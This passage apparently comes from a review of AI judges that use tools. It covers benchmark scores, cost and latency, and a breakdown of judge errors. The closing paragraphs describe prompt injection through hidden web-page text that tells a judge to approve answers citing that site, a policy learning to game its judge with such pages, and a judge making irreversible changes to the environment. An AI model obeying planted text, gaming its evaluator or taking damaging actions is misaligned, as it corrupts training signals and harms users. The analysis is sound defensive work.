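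Shi and colleagues tested four more models on one part of each domain, and tool access improved scores in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose score on file systems fell from 69.8 to 62.7. Scores also depend on the program that runs the judge. With ReAct, which makes the model write out its reasoning before each action, GPT-5 mini scored 51.1 on broad web search, almost ten points below its score without tools.

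DeepSeek-V3.2 scored higher when allowed more rounds of interaction, with most of the gain coming in the first few rounds. More reasoning did not reliably improve scores. GPT-5 mini averaged 72.4, 76.0 and 73.8 at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did no better with its thinking mode on.

AJ-Bench was built to require inspection, so it gives roughly an upper estimate of how much access helps, while the fixed pairs give a lower estimate. None of the judges in AJ-Bench were trained to inspect an environment. TIR-Judge improved on untrained Qwen3-8B with code, which suggests that such training could help, but nobody has tested this on AJ-Bench.

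### What each kind of judge costs

Nearly all of a scalar reward model's delay comes from the single pass through the language model, because the added scoring layer takes almost no time. *MCAIR* (2026) uses a similar small classifier on a model's internal state to detect unfaithful behaviour in agents. Once that state is available, the classifier returns a score in 0.12 to 0.18 milliseconds.

A text-only judge also has to generate its output one token at a time. In the same paper, calls to language-model judges took about one to three seconds on average. GPT-4o mini used about 1,160 tokens per case when it read only an agent's final answer, and 4,960 when it read the full record.

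A language model judge's output usually costs more than its input. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models graded the same material against rubrics, and the text they wrote, including their reasoning, accounted for 56% to 88% of the cost. The runs cost between \$1.01 and \$20.59, or 16 to 325 times as much as the cheapest alternative, which was apparently a model that scores without writing. Checking a whole rubric in one call instead of one criterion at a time cut Gemini's cost from \$20.59 to \$11.52.

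Tool calls also add to a judge's cost, because each call usually sends the earlier text back to the model. Suppose the prompt and answers take 2,000 tokens, and each of three tool calls adds 1,000. The model then reads 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 tokens in turn, 14,000 in all. Caching can avoid most of the repetition. *SeekJudge* (2026), which describes a judge for agents that operate computers, estimates the cost of small self-hosted models by charging only for the input of the longest request in each case. Caching does not reduce the cost of output, and GPT-5 mini's output tokens cost eight times as much as its input tokens.

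Xu and colleagues report that code execution added no inference time to TIR-Judge, and that TIR-Judge was more efficient than the judges they compared it with. This is plausible because a four-line program can replace a long attempt to count letters in prose, and because the training examples favoured judgments with fewer programs and less text. But those judges also write out their reasoning, so this does not show that TIR-Judge is as fast as a scalar reward model.

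The result also does not apply to search, where the judge must wait for a server and then read what it returns. The evaluation agent's fact-checker makes up to three searches per claim, so comparing two answers with 20 claims each could take 120 searches.

Delay matters most in training, where policy updates have to wait for scores. If a batch contains 4,096 answers and the system judges 100 at a time at two seconds each, scoring takes about 80 seconds. If the judge needs four such calls in sequence for each answer, it takes more than five minutes. You et al. suggest using a light assessment where it is sufficient and saving tools for cases with weak evidence. This would reduce the average scoring time, but the judge would have to recognise when its evidence is weak, and it may fail to do so when it is confident but wrong.

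### Errors that come with the tools

Search can return poor evidence, as when adding Google lowered RewardAgent's accuracy. In AJ-Bench, evidence can also be lost after the search. Because web pages are long, the judge's own model summarises each one first, and the judge receives only the summary. If the summary leaves out a release date, the judge cannot check the date even though the search found the right page. Shi and colleagues also excluded tasks about prices and other fast-changing facts, since a correct verdict could be wrong a week later.

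Finding the evidence is often the easier part. Shi and colleagues sorted DeepSeek-V3.2's mistakes into four types:

| Type of mistake | Share of failures, across parts and settings |
|---|---|
| Did not call a necessary tool | Up to 27% |
| Called the wrong tool | Up to 3% |
| Misread the tool's output | 30% to 83% |
| Reasoned wrongly from correct evidence | 11% to 68% |

The error types cover more than their names suggest. In one case classified as misread output, an agent had to fix a bug in a neural network, where one layer expected 256 inputs instead of 512. The judge read the whole file and traced the agent's irrelevant edit through several layers, but never checked the size of the faulty layer. It had looked for the wrong thing, much as TIR-Judge did when it wrote a program that missed a numbered list.

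In another case, the task was to move all files with duplicate content into a separate folder. The judge compared the files and correctly found that one copy of each was still in its original place. It considered the strict reading of the instruction, under which the attempt had failed, but accepted the attempt because it found the agent's interpretation defensible. A better tool would not have changed the verdict, because the judge already had the facts right.

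Retrieved pages can also contain instructions. A website might include a line, invisible to human visitors, that tells any language model reading it to rate answers citing the site as correct. A judge that obeys the line instead of treating it as evidence will give the wrong verdict. You et al. list this attack, called prompt injection, among the risks of giving judges access to search engines and other tools. Text-only judges are already exposed to instructions in the answer itself, and search adds exposure to instructions written by outsiders. The risk is greater in training, because a policy that chooses its own citations could learn to favour pages that happen to sway the judge. None of the four benchmarks plants such instructions, so a high score on them is not evidence that a judge can resist prompt injection.

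A judge that uses tools may change what it is judging. It might overwrite a file while testing a script, or delete a database row while checking that a delete command works. If several judgments share one environment, changes made during one can spoil the evidence for the next. AJ-Bench limits such damage to one case by replaying every attempt in a separate environment and running the office tasks on separate cloud machines. On a live system, some actions can't be undone, such as sending an email. You et al. recommend restricting what a judge's tools may do, setting explicit stopping rules, and passing a case to a person when the judge cannot settle it safely.
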